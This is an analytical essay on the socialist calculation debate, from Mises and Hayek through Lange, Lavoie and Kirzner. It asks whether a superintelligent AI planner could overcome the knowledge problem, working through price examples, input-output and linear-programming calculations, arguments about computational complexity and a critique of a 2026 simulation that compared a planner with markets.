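# The Knowledge Problem and Superintelligent Planners: Computation versus Discovery

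## The debate over socialist planning and its two readings

The knowledge problem is an argument in economics that no central planner can know enough to run an economy well. A central planner is a single authority, human or machine, that decides how a whole economy uses its resources. The argument came out of a debate about socialism that began in 1920, when people assumed the planners would be government ministries. The question now is whether it also holds against a superintelligent planner, an AI far more capable than any human or human organisation, with vast data and computing power. The answer matters to people who want to design a post-AGI order in advance, meaning the institutions that would govern resources and power once AI can do nearly all the work that people do.

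Economists disagree about whether unlimited computing power would let a planner run an economy well, largely because they disagree about what the original argument against socialist planning was. On the computational reading, the planner's task is to collect existing data and use them to solve a defined problem. More computing power helps, and enough of it might suffice. On the discovery reading, much of the knowledge a planner needs doesn't exist until people compete, experiment and choose, so a faster computer can't supply it in advance.

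### What a price does for a producer

Suppose a workshop has an order for two hundred steel gates and two possible designs. The heavy design takes 10 tonnes of steel and 100 hours of labour. The lighter one takes 6 tonnes of steel but 180 hours, because it needs more welding. An engineer can confirm that both designs work but not which is less wasteful, because one saves labour, the other saves steel, and hours can't be subtracted from tonnes.

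With prices, the manager can compare the cost of the two methods. At 500 euros a tonne for steel and 20 euros an hour for labour, the heavy gates cost 7,000 euros and the light ones 6,600, so the workshop makes light gates. If steel drops to 300 euros a tonne, the heavy gates cost 5,000 euros and the light ones 5,400, so the workshop switches. The manager doesn't need to know why steel got cheaper. The price roughly reflects what builders and carmakers would pay for the same tonne, so a manager who picks the cheaper method also tends to leave others the resources they want more.

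Peter Boettke and Virgil Storr give a starker example in their foreword to the 2015 edition of Lavoie's *Rivalry and Central Planning* (1985). Even if platinum were a better building material than brick, nobody would build platinum houses, because the price of platinum reflects the more valuable things people can do with it. They grant that a socialist society might find some way to avoid such an obvious mistake, but argue that it would have no general method for telling which of many workable projects are worth the resources they use up.

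### Mises's argument of 1920

The Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises argued that common ownership takes these prices away. According to *Hayek and Socialism* (Caldwell, 1997), he was responding most directly to the philosopher Otto Neurath, who wanted to continue wartime planning in peacetime. Neurath proposed a "natural accounting center" that would run the whole economy as one enterprise, using physical quantities instead of money.

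Mises (1920), in *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth*, wanted a case that would also hold against milder schemes, so he let the citizens of his imagined socialist state trade their rations, such as cigars for cigarettes, and use money to do it. Consumer goods therefore have prices, but ore, machines and factories do not, because the community owns them all and nobody can trade them. Boettke, Candela and Truitt (2024), in *The Socialist Calculation Debate*, lay out the reasoning in three steps. Without private property in the means of production, there is no market for them. Without a market, there are no prices that reflect how scarce they are, and without such prices, there is no way to calculate. The calculation problem is therefore that a planner cannot tell which way of producing something wastes least.

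Mises's example is a railway. A new line would make it cheaper to move some goods, but building it would use up labour, iron, coal and machines. The planning authority must decide whether to build the line and along which route. It can always issue an edict, but Mises thought the edict would rest on vague estimates, because the authority has no common unit for comparing the savings with the costs.

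Mises then considered the substitutes. One, proposed by many Marxists, was to count everything in hours of labour. Suppose two goods each take ten hours of work in total. The first uses two units of a raw material, each requiring an hour of labour, plus eight hours of direct work. The second uses one unit and nine hours. Counted in labour, the two goods are equal, although the first uses twice as much of a scarce material. Another substitute was to let state enterprises trade with one another, so that the coal syndicate would sell to the iron syndicate. Mises answered that a real price could form between them only if each owned what it sold, and then the system would no longer be socialist. He gave very little argument for this step, and Oskar Lange, his best-known socialist critic, attacked it directly.

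Later readers have disagreed about two further passages. In one, Mises conceded that a "static state", an economy in which the same events recur for ever, could do without calculation if it started from the arrangements left by a market. He thought this possible only in theory, because real conditions keep changing and socialism would change what people buy by levelling incomes. In the other, he compared the modern economy with that of an isolated farmer, who can weigh pasture against hunting without prices because the chains of production are short. In a large economy, he wrote, one man's mind is "too weak" to survey all the possibilities without a system of computation.

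### The replies and the post-war verdict

The socialist economists who answered in the 1930s understood scarcity. Henry Dickinson argued in 1933 that any economy can be written as a system of equations, and that a planning office could solve them by a different method from the market's. Friedrich Hayek, Mises's younger ally, published the 1920 paper in English in 1935 and added his own objections. By Caldwell's account, these included that planners would have to gather too much information, that the right equations would be hard to formulate, and that hundreds of thousands of them would have to be solved repeatedly. Lange replied that the planning board need not solve the equations on paper, because it could set prices and correct them wherever shortages or surpluses appeared. He also suggested that the socialist state put up a statue of Mises for having forced socialists to take the problem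 seriously. Hayek responded in 1940, and most famously in his 1945 essay "The Use of Knowledge in Society", that the relevant knowledge is scattered among millions of people.

Most economists thought Lange had won the debate. *Calculation, Complexity And Planning* (Cottrell and Cockshott, 1993) reconstructs the post-war account from Abram Bergson's 1948 survey. Joseph Schumpeter and Paul Samuelson gave much the same account. Early in the century, Vilfredo Pareto and Enrico Barone had shown that an ideal socialist allocation and an ideal competitive market satisfy the same equations. If Mises meant that rational planning was logically impossible even for planners with full information and unlimited powers of reasoning, then Barone had refuted him in advance. In this account, Hayek accepted that point and retreated to the weaker claim that planners could not solve all those equations in practice.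 Lange then refuted the weaker claim by showing that planners could use trial and error instead of solving the equations.

Bergson's generation regarded the theoretical question as closed, though they could still doubt that a Lange-style system would run smoothly in practice. The economist Robert Heilbroner, whose recollections Boettke and colleagues quote, remembered Lange's articles as "dazzling" and the victory as decisive. Because the remaining difficulties were practical, economists could hope that they would shrink as computers improved.

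### Lavoie's revision

Don Lavoie, who had studied computer science before he turned to economics, attacked this account in a 1981 article and then at length in his 1985 book. The article, *Critique of the Standard Account of the Socialist Calculation Debate*, opens with the warning that readers are likely to badly misunderstand a writer whose theoretical framework differs sharply from their own. Lavoie believed the whole profession had made this mistake.

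Lavoie thought the two sides had been answering different questions. Lange asked whether a planner can find equilibrium prices, at which supply matches demand, given people's wants, the available techniques and the stock of resources. Mises and Hayek asked how anyone finds out what to do while wants and techniques keep changing. Lavoie could point to the 1920 passage on the static state, where Mises had already granted the case that Lange later set out to prove. On this view, Hayek had not retreated.

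Lavoie went further and played down computation altogether. In his view, the problem was that nobody could write the equations down, not that there were too many to solve. Cottrell and Cockshott note that he even criticized Hayek for reprinting Barone and for talking about "thousands of equations", because such talk suggested that better computers might matter.

His companion book of the same year, *National Economic Planning*, contains the bluntest statement of the position. In a passage that AdamSmithWorks' *Peter Boettke on Don Lavoie and Central Planning* (2023) reproduces, Lavoie writes that the data relevant to the planner "do not exist". In the next sentence he says, more mildly, that the knowledge does exist but is dispersed among separate minds, and that no single agent can fully extract it. He treats these two claims as one, but the difference matters when the planner is an AI.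 An AI that could read people extraordinarily well might obtain knowledge they already have and cannot easily pass on, but it could not obtain knowledge that nobody has yet.

The book changed many minds, partly because socialist governments were themselves trying to repair their economies by the mid-1980s. In 1990 Heilbroner announced in *The New Yorker* that "Mises was right", but he credited Mises with the argument that no planning board could ever gather the enormous amount of information it would need. That is the computational reading, and it fits Mises's 1920 essay poorly, because in the essay planners could know exactly which goods people want most and still not know what to do. Heilbroner had changed his mind about who won the debate, but he had not adopted Lavoie's view of what the debate was about.

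Boettke and colleagues, who side with Lavoie, describe a series of articles from 2010 onwards that challenge the revision. Two of these, from 2020, are by Duncan Foley. He takes Mises to have said that no planner could find market-clearing prices for millions of goods, and he finds it ironic that Alan Turing and others were soon laying the groundwork for machines that could tackle problems of that size.

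Cottrell and Cockshott, an economist and a computer scientist who favour socialist planning, reject both histories. They agree with Lavoie that Lange's scheme is no model for a real economy, but they argue that computing is relevant, basing this on Mises's remark about the weakness of one man's mind. They ask whether something other than a human mind could plan a complex economy directly in physical terms. In 1993 they were already proposing neural networks, the technique behind today's AI systems, as a candidate.

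The passage supports them more than Lavoie allows. Mises's farmer manages without prices because he can survey the whole farm. If prices become necessary only when an economy is too large for the mind in charge to survey, then proposing a larger mind is a fair reply. It is a weaker reply to Mises's point about change, because seeing everything that exists would not by itself tell a planner how an untried method will turn out.

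### Three levels of understanding prices

Israel Kirzner studied under Mises and supervised Lavoie's dissertation. His paper *The Economic Calculation Debate* (1988) offers a way to sort out the dispute by distinguishing three levels at which a person can understand what prices are good for.

Kirzner's most basic level is scarcity. Prices give people a reason to use less of whatever is in short supply, as the workshop does with steel. The next level is communication. If a disaster destroys the main source of an important raw material, the material's price jumps and users everywhere cut back at once, although hardly any of them have heard about the disaster. The top level is discovery. At this level, the price system is valuable because it prompts people to notice what no one had known before, such as that the same good is selling at two prices in different parts of one market, or that there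 is a better way to make it.

Scarcity and communication belong to the computational reading, because in both cases somebody already knows the facts. When the mine collapses, the news has to reach everyone who should act on it, and they have to work out what to do. A planner with good sensors, a fast network and enough processing power could in principle do both. Discovery belongs to the other reading, because somebody has to notice something before there is anything to communicate. Kirzner observes that standard economics handled scarcity well, came late to communication, and tends to explain how prices deal with scarcity without mentioning discovery. An economist trained that way could study Lange's proposal closely and not notice that it leaves discovery out.

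### When the discovery view appeared

Lavoie held that Mises's argument contained the discovery view from the start and that later statements only made it clearer. Kirzner agreed that the 1920 argument rests on this view, but added that nobody, including Mises, had noticed, and that the Austrians came to understand their own position only by answering Lange and his allies.

Kirzner's evidence is good. Mises's 1920 essay treats market prices as more or less correct. Its list of the limits of calculating in money includes the changing value of money itself and things that have no price, such as the beauty of a waterfall that a waterworks would spoil, but not the possibility that a price might be wrong and mislead the people who rely on it. As late as 1932, Mises wrote that the main schools of economic theory, including his own, differed only in how they expressed the same basic idea, a remark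 Kirzner finds close to astonishing. In 1935, Hayek still described the economic problem as one of distributing available resources between uses, the formula he attacked ten years later. Mises first put the entrepreneur's search for mistaken prices at the centre of his theory in 1940, in the German book that became *Human Action*. Kirzner recalls that even in the mid-1950s, Mises's graduate students struggled to see what set his approach apart from the mainstream.

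Kirzner sees no real conflict with Lavoie here, since an idea can underlie an argument before its author can state it. But Kirzner's chronology seems to fit what Mises wrote in 1920 better than Lavoie's does. Caldwell's view is close to Kirzner's, since he finds only fleeting glimpses of the mature position in Hayek's two essays of 1935.

Kirzner also criticizes Hayek's 1945 essay, which most people now treat as the classic text on the subject, for not separating two things that prices do. A price that already balances supply and demand lets strangers fit their plans together without knowing one another's reasons. A price that is out of line offers a profit to whoever spots the error, and so draws out information that everyone had overlooked. Hayek explained the first function so well that Kirzner doubts he ever saw how sharply it differs from the second. This helps explain how the economist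 Daron Acemoglu, according to Truth on the Market's *How Much Information Do Markets Require?* (2023), could take Hayek to mean that central planning fails because nobody could collect the necessary information and compute the right allocation. Much of the essay does invite that reading.

Joseph Salerno objects to treating Mises and Hayek as one school on socialist planning. Salerno (1990), in *Ludwig von Mises as Social Rationalist*, argues that Mises's case concerned calculation and had nothing to do with knowledge. In his later writings, Mises repeatedly supposed that the planners knew the latest technology, consumers' preferences and the available resources, and still declared their problem insoluble. In his postscript to Mises's 1920 essay, Salerno insists that Mises meant "impossible" literally, not merely that socialism would innovate less or miss out on decentralised knowledge. Others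 in the Austrian tradition resist separating the two arguments. Caldwell reports that Leland Yeager and Kirzner regard them as complementary, while Boettke attributes any difference in emphasis to the different audiences Mises and Hayek were addressing.

Salerno may well be right about what Mises meant, but his version of the argument is the one most vulnerable to a superintelligent planner. Bergson thought Barone had already answered the argument for planners with full information and unlimited powers of reasoning. In the 1920 essay, Mises himself allowed that the authority might work out the value of any means of production by asking which wants would go unmet without it. He denied only that it could turn the answer into a money price. This concession had no practical importance for a ministry in 1920, but it comes close to giving up the argument if a machine could do the exercise for every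 tonne of steel in the economy.

Mises, as Salerno reads him, can still appeal to time. Entrepreneurs bid for steel today according to the price they expect gates to sell for next year, and no inventory of present wants and stocks contains next year's prices. But this argument depends on what nobody knows yet, so it is again about knowledge.

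## Replacing markets by computing prices

In 1908 Barone published the result that Bergson's generation later took as the answer to Mises's 1920 argument. He imagined a Ministry of Production that owns the land and the factories and aims to make its people as well off as possible. The ministry uses no money, but its accounts give every good and resource a rate of equivalence, so that a coat might count as so many hours of a certain kind of work. It has to find these rates and decide how much of everything to produce. Each resource supplies one equation, because the amounts going to its uses must add up to the amount available. Each product supplies two, because output must match what people want at the going rates, and the product's rate must equal its lowest cost of production. There are as many equations as unknowns, which Barone took to mean that the problem has a definite solution.

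These are the equations of a competitive market, except for who receives the income from land and capital. Barone concluded that prices, interest, rent and profit would all have to return under other names. Dapprich and Greenwood (2024) point out in *Cybersocialism and the Future of the Socialist Calculation Debate* that he assumed the ministry already knew the supply of every resource and the "production functions", which give the output each combination of inputs can yield.

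Pareto counted the equations for a toy economy of 100 people and 700 goods. Each person has 699 equations for weighing 699 goods against the remaining one, plus one for keeping within a budget, which makes 70,000 for 100 people. Another 699 set supply equal to demand in all but one market, which then balances automatically, so the total is 70,699. Hayek (1940), in an article reprinted in *Individualism and Economic Order*, quotes Pareto's conclusion that even someone who knew all these equations could solve them only by watching what the market did.

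### Lange's planning board

In *On the Economic Theory of Socialism*, Lange (1936) described how his trial-and-error alternative would work. People choose their own jobs and spend their wages as they like, so markets set wages and the prices of consumer goods. The state owns the mines, mills and machine works, and a Central Planning Board publishes a list of prices for everything these enterprises trade with one another.

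Managers must treat the board's prices as fixed and follow two rules. They must choose the combination of inputs with the lowest average cost at those prices, and they must expand output until marginal cost, the cost of producing one more unit, equals the price of the product. The board then raises the price of any good in shortage, lowers the price of any good in surplus, and publishes the new list. Lange thought the board could start with prices picked at random.

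Suppose, for example, that at a price of p the coal mines, following the second rule, produce 10 + p thousand tonnes, while coal users order 100 − 2p thousand tonnes. The board starts with a price of 20 and raises it by 0.2 for every thousand tonnes of shortage.

| Round | Price | Ordered | Produced | Shortage | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 60 | 30 | 30 | +6 |
| 2 | 26 | 48 | 36 | 12 | +2.4 |
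| 3 | 28.4 | 43.2 | 38.4 | 4.8 | +0.96 |
| 4 | 29.36 | 41.28 | 39.36 | 1.92 | +0.38 |

The price converges to 30, where orders and output both equal 40. Each correction removes 60 per cent of the remaining error. The scheme is attractive because the board can correct the price using only the size of the shortage, without knowing either formula.

But the price may never settle if the corrections are too large. If the board changed the price by 0.7 for every thousand tonnes of shortage or surplus instead of 0.2, the price would jump from 20 to 41, fall to 17.9, rise to 43.3 and keep swinging more widely. Lange later acknowledged that he had simply assumed the corrections would settle down.

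### Hayek's objections

Hayek granted in 1940 that the procedure would work if wants, techniques and resources stayed the same for long periods. Since they change daily, he thought the practical question was which system adjusts faster. Suppose demand for coal grows by 9 thousand tonnes every round, so that the right price rises by 3 each time. Under the board's rule, with its original correction of 0.2, the price eventually stays 5 below the right one, leaving a shortage of 15 thousand tonnes in every round.

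Hayek gave reasons to expect long rounds. In a market, a price moves as soon as the people directly concerned learn of a change. The board can act only after managers have reported, officials have checked the reports and cleared up the contradictions, and everyone has received the new list. He also complained that neither Lange nor Dickinson, who by then had proposed much the same scheme, said how long a price would stay in force. To keep the list manageable, the board would have to set one price for a whole class of goods, ignoring differences of quality, place and date. A manager could not pay extra to relieve a sudden local shortage, because the official price would not yet reflect it.

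His point about goods made to special order is different, because a board that sets prices by watching for shortages and surpluses would have none to observe. Most ships, buildings and heavy machines are made under individual contracts. Producers seldom make the same thing twice in a short time, and the set of possible suppliers and customers changes with each job. The board would have to examine the calculations of every potential supplier and buyer, case by case.

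If the board were a superintelligent planner, most of the delay would disappear. Correcting the coal price ten times as often would cut the board's standing error from 5 to 0.5, and a machine could do far better than that, with a separate price for every grade of coal at every depot. It could also examine all the bids for a ship in moments. Hayek argued that an authority that did this would have taken over the functions of the entrepreneur, turning Lange's scheme into complete central direction. That was a serious objection to Lange's scheme, because Lange wanted to avoid central direction, but it doesn't apply to a planner that intends to direct everything.

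Other objections in the 1940 article would still apply even if the board set prices faster. Managers must treat prices as constant even when they know a change is coming, although real costs depend on buying at the right moment. Inspectors must judge what managers could have done as well as what they did, so managers will avoid risks and keep a defensible record. And because the board fixes the price, someone who thinks he knows a cheaper method cannot prove it by underselling existing producers and must convince the board first. This last objection already belongs to the discovery reading, because it treats the lowest cost as something people have to discover by trying.

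### What Lange claimed for the computer

Lange returned to the argument in a short 1967 essay, "The Computer and the Market". He said that if he were rewriting his old article, he would answer Hayek with "so what's the trouble?", because planners could put the equations on a computer and have the solution in less than a second. He called the market a computing device from before the age of electronics.

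He also applied the complaint about delay to markets. They too find prices by trial and error, and slowly, sometimes overshooting for years, as in business cycles. Every wrong price along the way makes some people richer and others poorer, whereas a computer can discard wrong prices before anyone has to trade at them.

Lange still saw a role for markets in the essay, though readers often take it to say that computers have made them obsolete. He expected some problems to be too large for any computer, or too expensive to compute, and he wanted socialist countries to go on selling consumer goods in markets, where sales would confirm or correct the forecasts. He thought current market prices were of little use for long-term investment, because a big investment changes incomes, techniques and even wants. He proposed that planners instead choose a goal, such as the fastest growth of national income,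 and compute each resource's future value for reaching it. He did not explain how they would know future techniques.

### Planning in physical units

Planners can also skip prices and compute quantities directly. The standard tool is the economist Wassily Leontief's input-output model. Imagine an economy that makes only steel and energy. Producing a unit of steel takes 0.2 units of steel and 0.4 of energy, and producing a unit of energy takes 0.3 of steel and 0.1 of energy. Households and other final users want 60 units of steel and 30 of energy.

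The plan has to cover these final demands and also everything that the two industries use up themselves. If x stands for the total outputs, d for the final demands and A for the table of input requirements, then x = Ax + d. Solving for x gives

x = (I − A)⁻¹d, with A = [[0.2, 0.3], [0.4, 0.1]] and d = (60, 30),

where I is the matrix that leaves any list of quantities unchanged. The answer is x = (105, 80). Of the 105 units of steel, the steel industry uses 21 and the energy industry 24, which leaves the required 60. Of the 80 units of energy, the two industries use 42 and 8, leaving 30.

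We can also get the same answer by starting with the final demand of 60 units of steel and 30 of energy and repeatedly adding the inputs needed, a method that matters for computing time. Meeting the final demand requires another 21 units of steel and 27 of energy. Producing those requires 12.3 and 11.1 more, and so on. The running total for steel goes 60, 81, 93.3, 99.1, 102.1, and each round roughly halves the distance to 105.

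Samothrakis (2020), in *Open Loop In Natura Economic Planning*, extends the textbook model, which leaves out time and assumes that doubling output always doubles the inputs. He lets the requirements vary with scale, keeps track of inventories and recalculates the plan every night. In his simulations, planning for 50,000 industrial goods and 5,000 final goods was easy on ordinary hardware. He wants to provide necessities outside the market, not to replace the market altogether. He grants that the objection from knowledge, that a planner would not know what to compute, is "still very valid", but thinks it has little force for basic needs such as food and shelter, which most people rank similarly.

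The table A can contain only techniques that somebody already knows. It also has just one column per product, so the planner must choose a technique for each product before the calculation begins. The calculation therefore leaves out the decision Mises was asking about. A planner using the input-output model can work out how much steel to make for a given number of gates, but not whether to build the heavy gates or the light ones.

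The Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich, who worked on methods for the Soviet planning board, addressed that choice with his technique, linear programming, which finds the plan that best meets a stated goal within stated limits. In the gate example, an order for heavy gates takes 10 tonnes of steel and 100 hours of labour, and an order for light ones takes 6 tonnes and 180 hours. The planner has 84 tonnes and 1,320 hours and wants to fill as many orders as possible. Making only heavy gates would use up the steel after 8.4 orders, and making only light ones would use up the labour after 7.3. The best plan is six heavy orders and four light ones, ten in all, which uses all the steel and labour.

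The same calculation yields shadow prices, which measure how much one more unit of each resource would add to the goal. Here, either 15 more tonnes of steel or 300 more hours of labour would allow one more order, so a tonne of steel is worth 20 hours of labour. The workshop manager, paying market prices, would have been indifferent between the two designs at exactly this ratio. Kantorovich's method therefore provides the common unit that Mises said a planner would lack, as long as the planner has a goal, has a full list of techniques and knows the stocks.

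The goal was easy to define here because there was only one product. With many products, the planner has to decide how many towels a nappy is worth. Kantorovich fixed the proportions in advance and maximised the number of complete sets, but somebody still has to choose the proportions. Dapprich and Greenwood treat this as a separate "demand side" problem, which Mises had set aside in 1920.

### How long the calculation would take

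Economists have disputed for decades whether a real economy is too big for such methods. Nguyen (2024), in *The Incompleteness of Central Planning*, recounts a recent exchange that began in 2013, when Lucas Engelhardt argued that solving a planner's equations would take unrealistically long. Cottrell replied in 2021 that there are much faster methods than Gaussian elimination, the schoolbook way of solving simultaneous equations, and that computers keep improving. In 2023 Engelhardt and Paul Cwik revised the model and still found existing supercomputers too weak, but they conceded that the problem is technological and that technology may solve it.

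Cottrell is right that the choice of method matters. The Soviet economy of 1983 had about 12 million distinct products. Gaussian elimination on 12 million equations takes roughly 10²¹ operations, which would take a machine doing a trillion operations a second more than thirty years. But most products use only a small number of others directly. If each uses 200, one round of the step-by-step method above needs about 5 billion operations. Fifty rounds, which is more than enough if each one halves the error, would take the same machine well under a second of arithmetic, or perhaps a few seconds including the time to fetch the data. Cockshott and Cottrell base their proposals on repeated balancing of this kind, and they are clearly right that solving time is no obstacle for the plain input-output problem.

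Choosing among techniques is harder. *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You* (Shalizi 2012), an essay on Francis Spufford's novel *Red Plenty*, examines Kantorovich's version of the problem. Under the best general guarantee for solving linear programmes, the number of steps grows roughly as the number of variables to the power 3.5, so a problem a thousand times larger takes about 30 billion times as long. Shalizi generously assumes that a desktop computer could plan for 12 million products in one second. But a winter coat in Smolensk is no use to somebody in Moscow, so a planner who accounts for transport must treat coats in the two cities as different goods. With a thousand locations, the same computer would need 30 billion seconds, or about a thousand years.

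Shalizi then considers three ways to make the planners' problem easier. Computing only the prices and leaving the rest to firms would not help, as far as anyone knows, because finding the best prices is as hard as finding the best plan. The guaranteed solving time already allows for a plan that only comes close to the best one, and accepting a larger error saves very little time. Splitting the economy into parts and planning each separately fails because all the parts draw on the same supply of labour, among other things. Planners who ignored these connections would end up with many small optimisers interfering with one another, which Shalizi says is very much like having firms.

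Shalizi's estimate of a thousand years looks weaker than his general argument. It is an upper limit for any linear programme, and planning problems have a lot of structure that makes them easier to solve. The coat in Smolensk, for example, is directly connected to only a few suppliers and transport routes. Shalizi acknowledges that special structure might help, but he examines only the case where the economy splits into wholly separate pieces, and a problem can be much easier than the worst case without splitting that way. Hardware is not much of a barrier either. By his figures, a machine a thousand times faster than the desktop would finish within a year. The largest supercomputers of 2012 were faster than that, though this kind of calculation is hard to divide neatly among many processors.

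His argument that added detail can require more computation than hardware can supply is stronger. If planners distinguish a million combinations of place and date for each product, the computation is about 10²¹ times what it was for the 12 million products alone. No planner, however fast, can make its categories as fine as it likes, but it can choose where to use finer ones, as any large company does.

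Shalizi's best argument is that fixed costs make the best plan hard to find. A regular flight from Moscow to Novosibirsk needs a crew, fuel and a runway even if the plane is nearly empty. The planner can't run half a flight, so it can't move from one plan to another through small adjustments. With 50 possible routes, there are more than a million billion combinations of routes to open or close. Some problems of this type have shortcuts, but no known method is fast for all of them, and fixed costs occur throughout a modern economy, from steel mills to software. More computing power would let a planner search more combinations, but the search would still be incomplete.

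Shalizi observes that fixed costs are also a problem for the case for markets. The theorems economists use to argue that competitive markets are efficient assume there are no fixed costs. When these costs are large, real markets tend to produce monopolies and outcomes that depend on who started first.

Results on how hard it is to find equilibrium prices also apply to both planners and markets. Fast methods exist for some simple kinds of preferences, but computer scientists place the general task among problems for which nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. A planner may therefore never find the exact equilibrium of a large economy, but traders, who also have limited time and ability to calculate, presumably don't find it either. Shalizi cites work by Rob Axtell on an economy in which people trade in pairs. Such an economy settles down faster than any known central method, but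 where it ends up depends on who traded with whom, so this is not quite the same problem.

### Is planning uncomputable?

Some critics argue that planning is uncomputable, meaning that no step-by-step procedure is certain to finish with the right answer, however fast the computer. Robert Murphy, an Austrian-school economist, made an argument of this type in 2006, using a proof by the mathematician Georg Cantor. Cantor had shown that no list, even an infinite one, can contain every number between 0 and 1. Given any list, one can construct a number that differs from the first entry in the first decimal place, from the second entry in the second place, and so on, so it can't be on the list. According to Nguyen, Murphy held that a socialist planner would need more prices than even an infinite list can contain.

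Cottrell, Cockshott and Greg Michaelson answered in 2007 that all conceivable goods can be listed one after another, and so can their prices. Even if the list is endless, it is countable, so Cantor's proof does not apply to it. They did abandon Lange's market socialism, arguing that the economic theory behind it relies on mathematics that no finite procedure can carry out. Their own planner works towards targets and adjusts them to what consumers buy, so it does not need to find an equilibrium. They also argued that any proof that central computation is impossible would apply equally to computation in markets.

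Nguyen replies that a list can exist even if no procedure can sort it correctly. For instance, no algorithm can take an arbitrary rule for making choices and always determine whether it amounts to a consistent set of preferences. He also appeals to Kurt Gödel's 1931 theorems, which imply that any consistent formal system containing basic arithmetic leaves some arithmetical questions undecided. Nguyen infers that human minds can handle problems that no machine can, and that a market of human minds therefore outperforms any central computer. On this view, planning would fail even with perfect data and unlimited computing power.

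The argument doesn't hold up well. An actual plan covers a finite number of goods over a finite number of days, and nobody needs to specify quantities beyond the nearest gram. If the data and the goal are given, as Nguyen allows, then the number of possible plans is finite, and a computer could go through them one by one and pick the best. The problem is therefore computable, and the remaining question is time, since the search might take billions of years.

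Nguyen notes that a machine writing out all the decimals of π would never stop, but a machine can deliver as many decimals as anyone asks for, and an engineer building a bridge needs only a few. Similarly, a proof that no procedure can find the perfect answer in every case doesn't rule out one that finds a good answer in most cases. This only partly answers the objection, because for certain problems even getting reliably close is as hard as finding the exact optimum. But those results also concern the worst case, and a planner only needs to do better than the alternative, which doesn't require a guarantee.

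As for minds and machines, the passage from Gödel that Nguyen quotes is more cautious than the use he makes of it. Gödel wrote that either the human mind surpasses all machines, or there are questions in number theory that the human mind cannot decide either. His theorems don't settle which. Nguyen needs the first alternative, and he needs it to matter for running a steel mill, which nobody has shown. (He also reports an argument that a planner cannot fully predict a system of which it is itself a part. That argument is stronger when the economy contains minds equal to the planner's.)

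Cottrell and his co-authors are therefore mostly right that such proofs would count equally against markets. Nguyen's better answer comes from the economist Roger Koppl, who says that a market has no goal of its own and so can arrive at results nobody could have computed in advance. A planner has to know what it is trying to compute. This argument returns to the discovery reading of the knowledge problem. It is no longer a theorem about computers, so it has to be judged by evidence about how economies gain new knowledge.

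### A simulated contest

A computer simulation in June 2026 compared a planner with two markets in the same artificial economies. Fernández Salguero (2026) reran the program and examined its design in *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning*. Each economy has 150 industries, ten regions and 140 firms. The planner receives demand figures with an average error of about 3 per cent, solves the input-output equations and gives priority to essential goods. In the ordinary market, firms respond to expected profit margins while prices adjust to excess demand over ten rounds, much as they do under Lange's planning board. The second market has smoother prices and extra supply from hedging. A separate part of the program scores the results on eleven kinds of loss, including unmet demand, inequality, corruption, pollution and administrative cost.

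The planner did much better than either market, with a mean loss of 0.10 against 0.27 for the improved market and 0.31 for the ordinary one. It beat the improved market in all fifteen economies of the main test and under every tested weighting of the eleven losses. An automated search for conditions that would make the planner lose found none, although the improved market came close in a supply crunch. Fernández Salguero added a hundred more economies, and the planner won in all of them.

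He then gives a long list of reasons not to take this as a victory for planning:

- The program assigns firms to industries at random. In a typical economy 61 of the 150 industries have no firm at all, and no firm can ever move into them, whereas the planner sets an output for every industry.
- The planner uses the table of input requirements, but the market firms neither buy inputs according to it nor learn anything from it.
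- The planner receives figures based on the hidden local information that, in Hayek's argument, a centre would struggle to collect.
- One rule pushes the planner's supply of essential goods up towards 94 per cent of demand, and unmet essential demand is one of the main things the program scores. The markets have no comparable rule.
- The program sets the planner's violations of people's rights to zero before the contest starts.

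The program also wrongly compares the planner's total output with final demand, although industries use up part of that output themselves. In the steel and energy example, this would be like counting all 105 units of steel towards a demand for 60. The effect of these faults on the scores is hard to judge, because Fernández Salguero did not rerun the contest with them repaired. But the markets could hardly have won when two industries in five had no producer.

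The most important omission is innovation, which appears only as a penalty that grows when the program simulates certain disturbances. Neither the planner nor any firm in either market invents a product or finds a cheaper method. The techniques are fixed from the start, and the planner has the full list. The comparison can therefore test at most the computational reading, because it leaves out everything the discovery reading is about.

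In the benchmark, solving the input-output equations for 2,600 industries took less than a hundredth of a second. Fernández Salguero concludes that data, incentives, changing conditions and disagreement about goals hold planning back, rather than the size of the calculation.

### How far computing power goes

If a planner knows the techniques, the stocks and the goal, computing power solves most of the knowledge problem under the computational reading. It removes Pareto's objection about the number of equations and most of Hayek's objection about delay. It also provides, through shadow prices, the common unit that Mises thought only a market could supply. Fixed costs will prevent the planner from finding the best plan, but they also prevent markets from reaching the best outcome, and a superintelligent planner would probably search the possibilities better than firms do. However, a faster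 processor does not collect the data, which the computational reading assumes exist somewhere.

Barone made much the same distinction. He wrote in 1908 that if the techniques were fixed, solving the equations on paper would be a gigantic job but not an impossible one. But he thought it "frankly inconceivable" that the ministry could work out in advance which techniques were cheapest. It would have to try them at full scale, because the advantage of a new method often appears only in a larger plant. Some of the trials would fail, and the ministry would have to write off those plants, just as a market ruins the firms that guess wrong. He thought socialists who hoped planning would spare society this waste did not understand production.

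## Collecting knowledge that is scattered or unspoken

A planner with a fast enough computer still needs data. Hayek (1945) argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* that no single mind ever has the data for a whole economy, because they exist only as incomplete and often contradictory pieces held by millions of people. He granted that if a planner did have all the data, finding the best plan would be a matter of pure logic.

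### Knowledge of time and place

Hayek distinguished scientific knowledge, meaning general rules that a committee of experts might well hold, from knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place". His examples are a shipper who makes a living by filling the empty holds of tramp steamers, an estate agent who makes one by knowing about temporary opportunities, and someone in a factory who knows that a machine is standing idle. Hayek thought such knowledge was as useful to society as knowledge of better techniques.

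Hayek argued that a ministry could not collect scattered knowledge by asking for statistics, because statistics lump together things that differ in details such as location and quality. A report that a region holds 400 tonnes of steel would not show that 30 of those tonnes have rusted. Planners would therefore have to leave many decisions to the "man on the spot". He would also need to know something about the rest of the economy, and Hayek thought he could learn enough from prices.

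Suppose a source of tin disappears, or somebody finds a new use for tin. In either case the price rises and users cut back. Some switch to substitutes, whose prices then rise too, so users of the substitutes also cut back, and so on through the economy. Hayek considered it very significant that none of these people needs to know whether supply fell or demand rose.

### Sending the knowledge to a centre

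Cockshott and Cottrell (1997), in *Information and Economics*, reply that much of this knowledge now reaches central computers every day. Hayek's shipper knew about empty cargo space that others didn't, but since American Airlines built its SABRE booking system, any travel agent can find an empty seat on almost any route. Firms record their inputs and outputs in spreadsheets, which are easy to copy, and shops record what they sell. When knowledge is too local to send, such as which worker is fastest at which task, a factory can use it to work out how to meet its part of the plan, as the plants of large companies already do.

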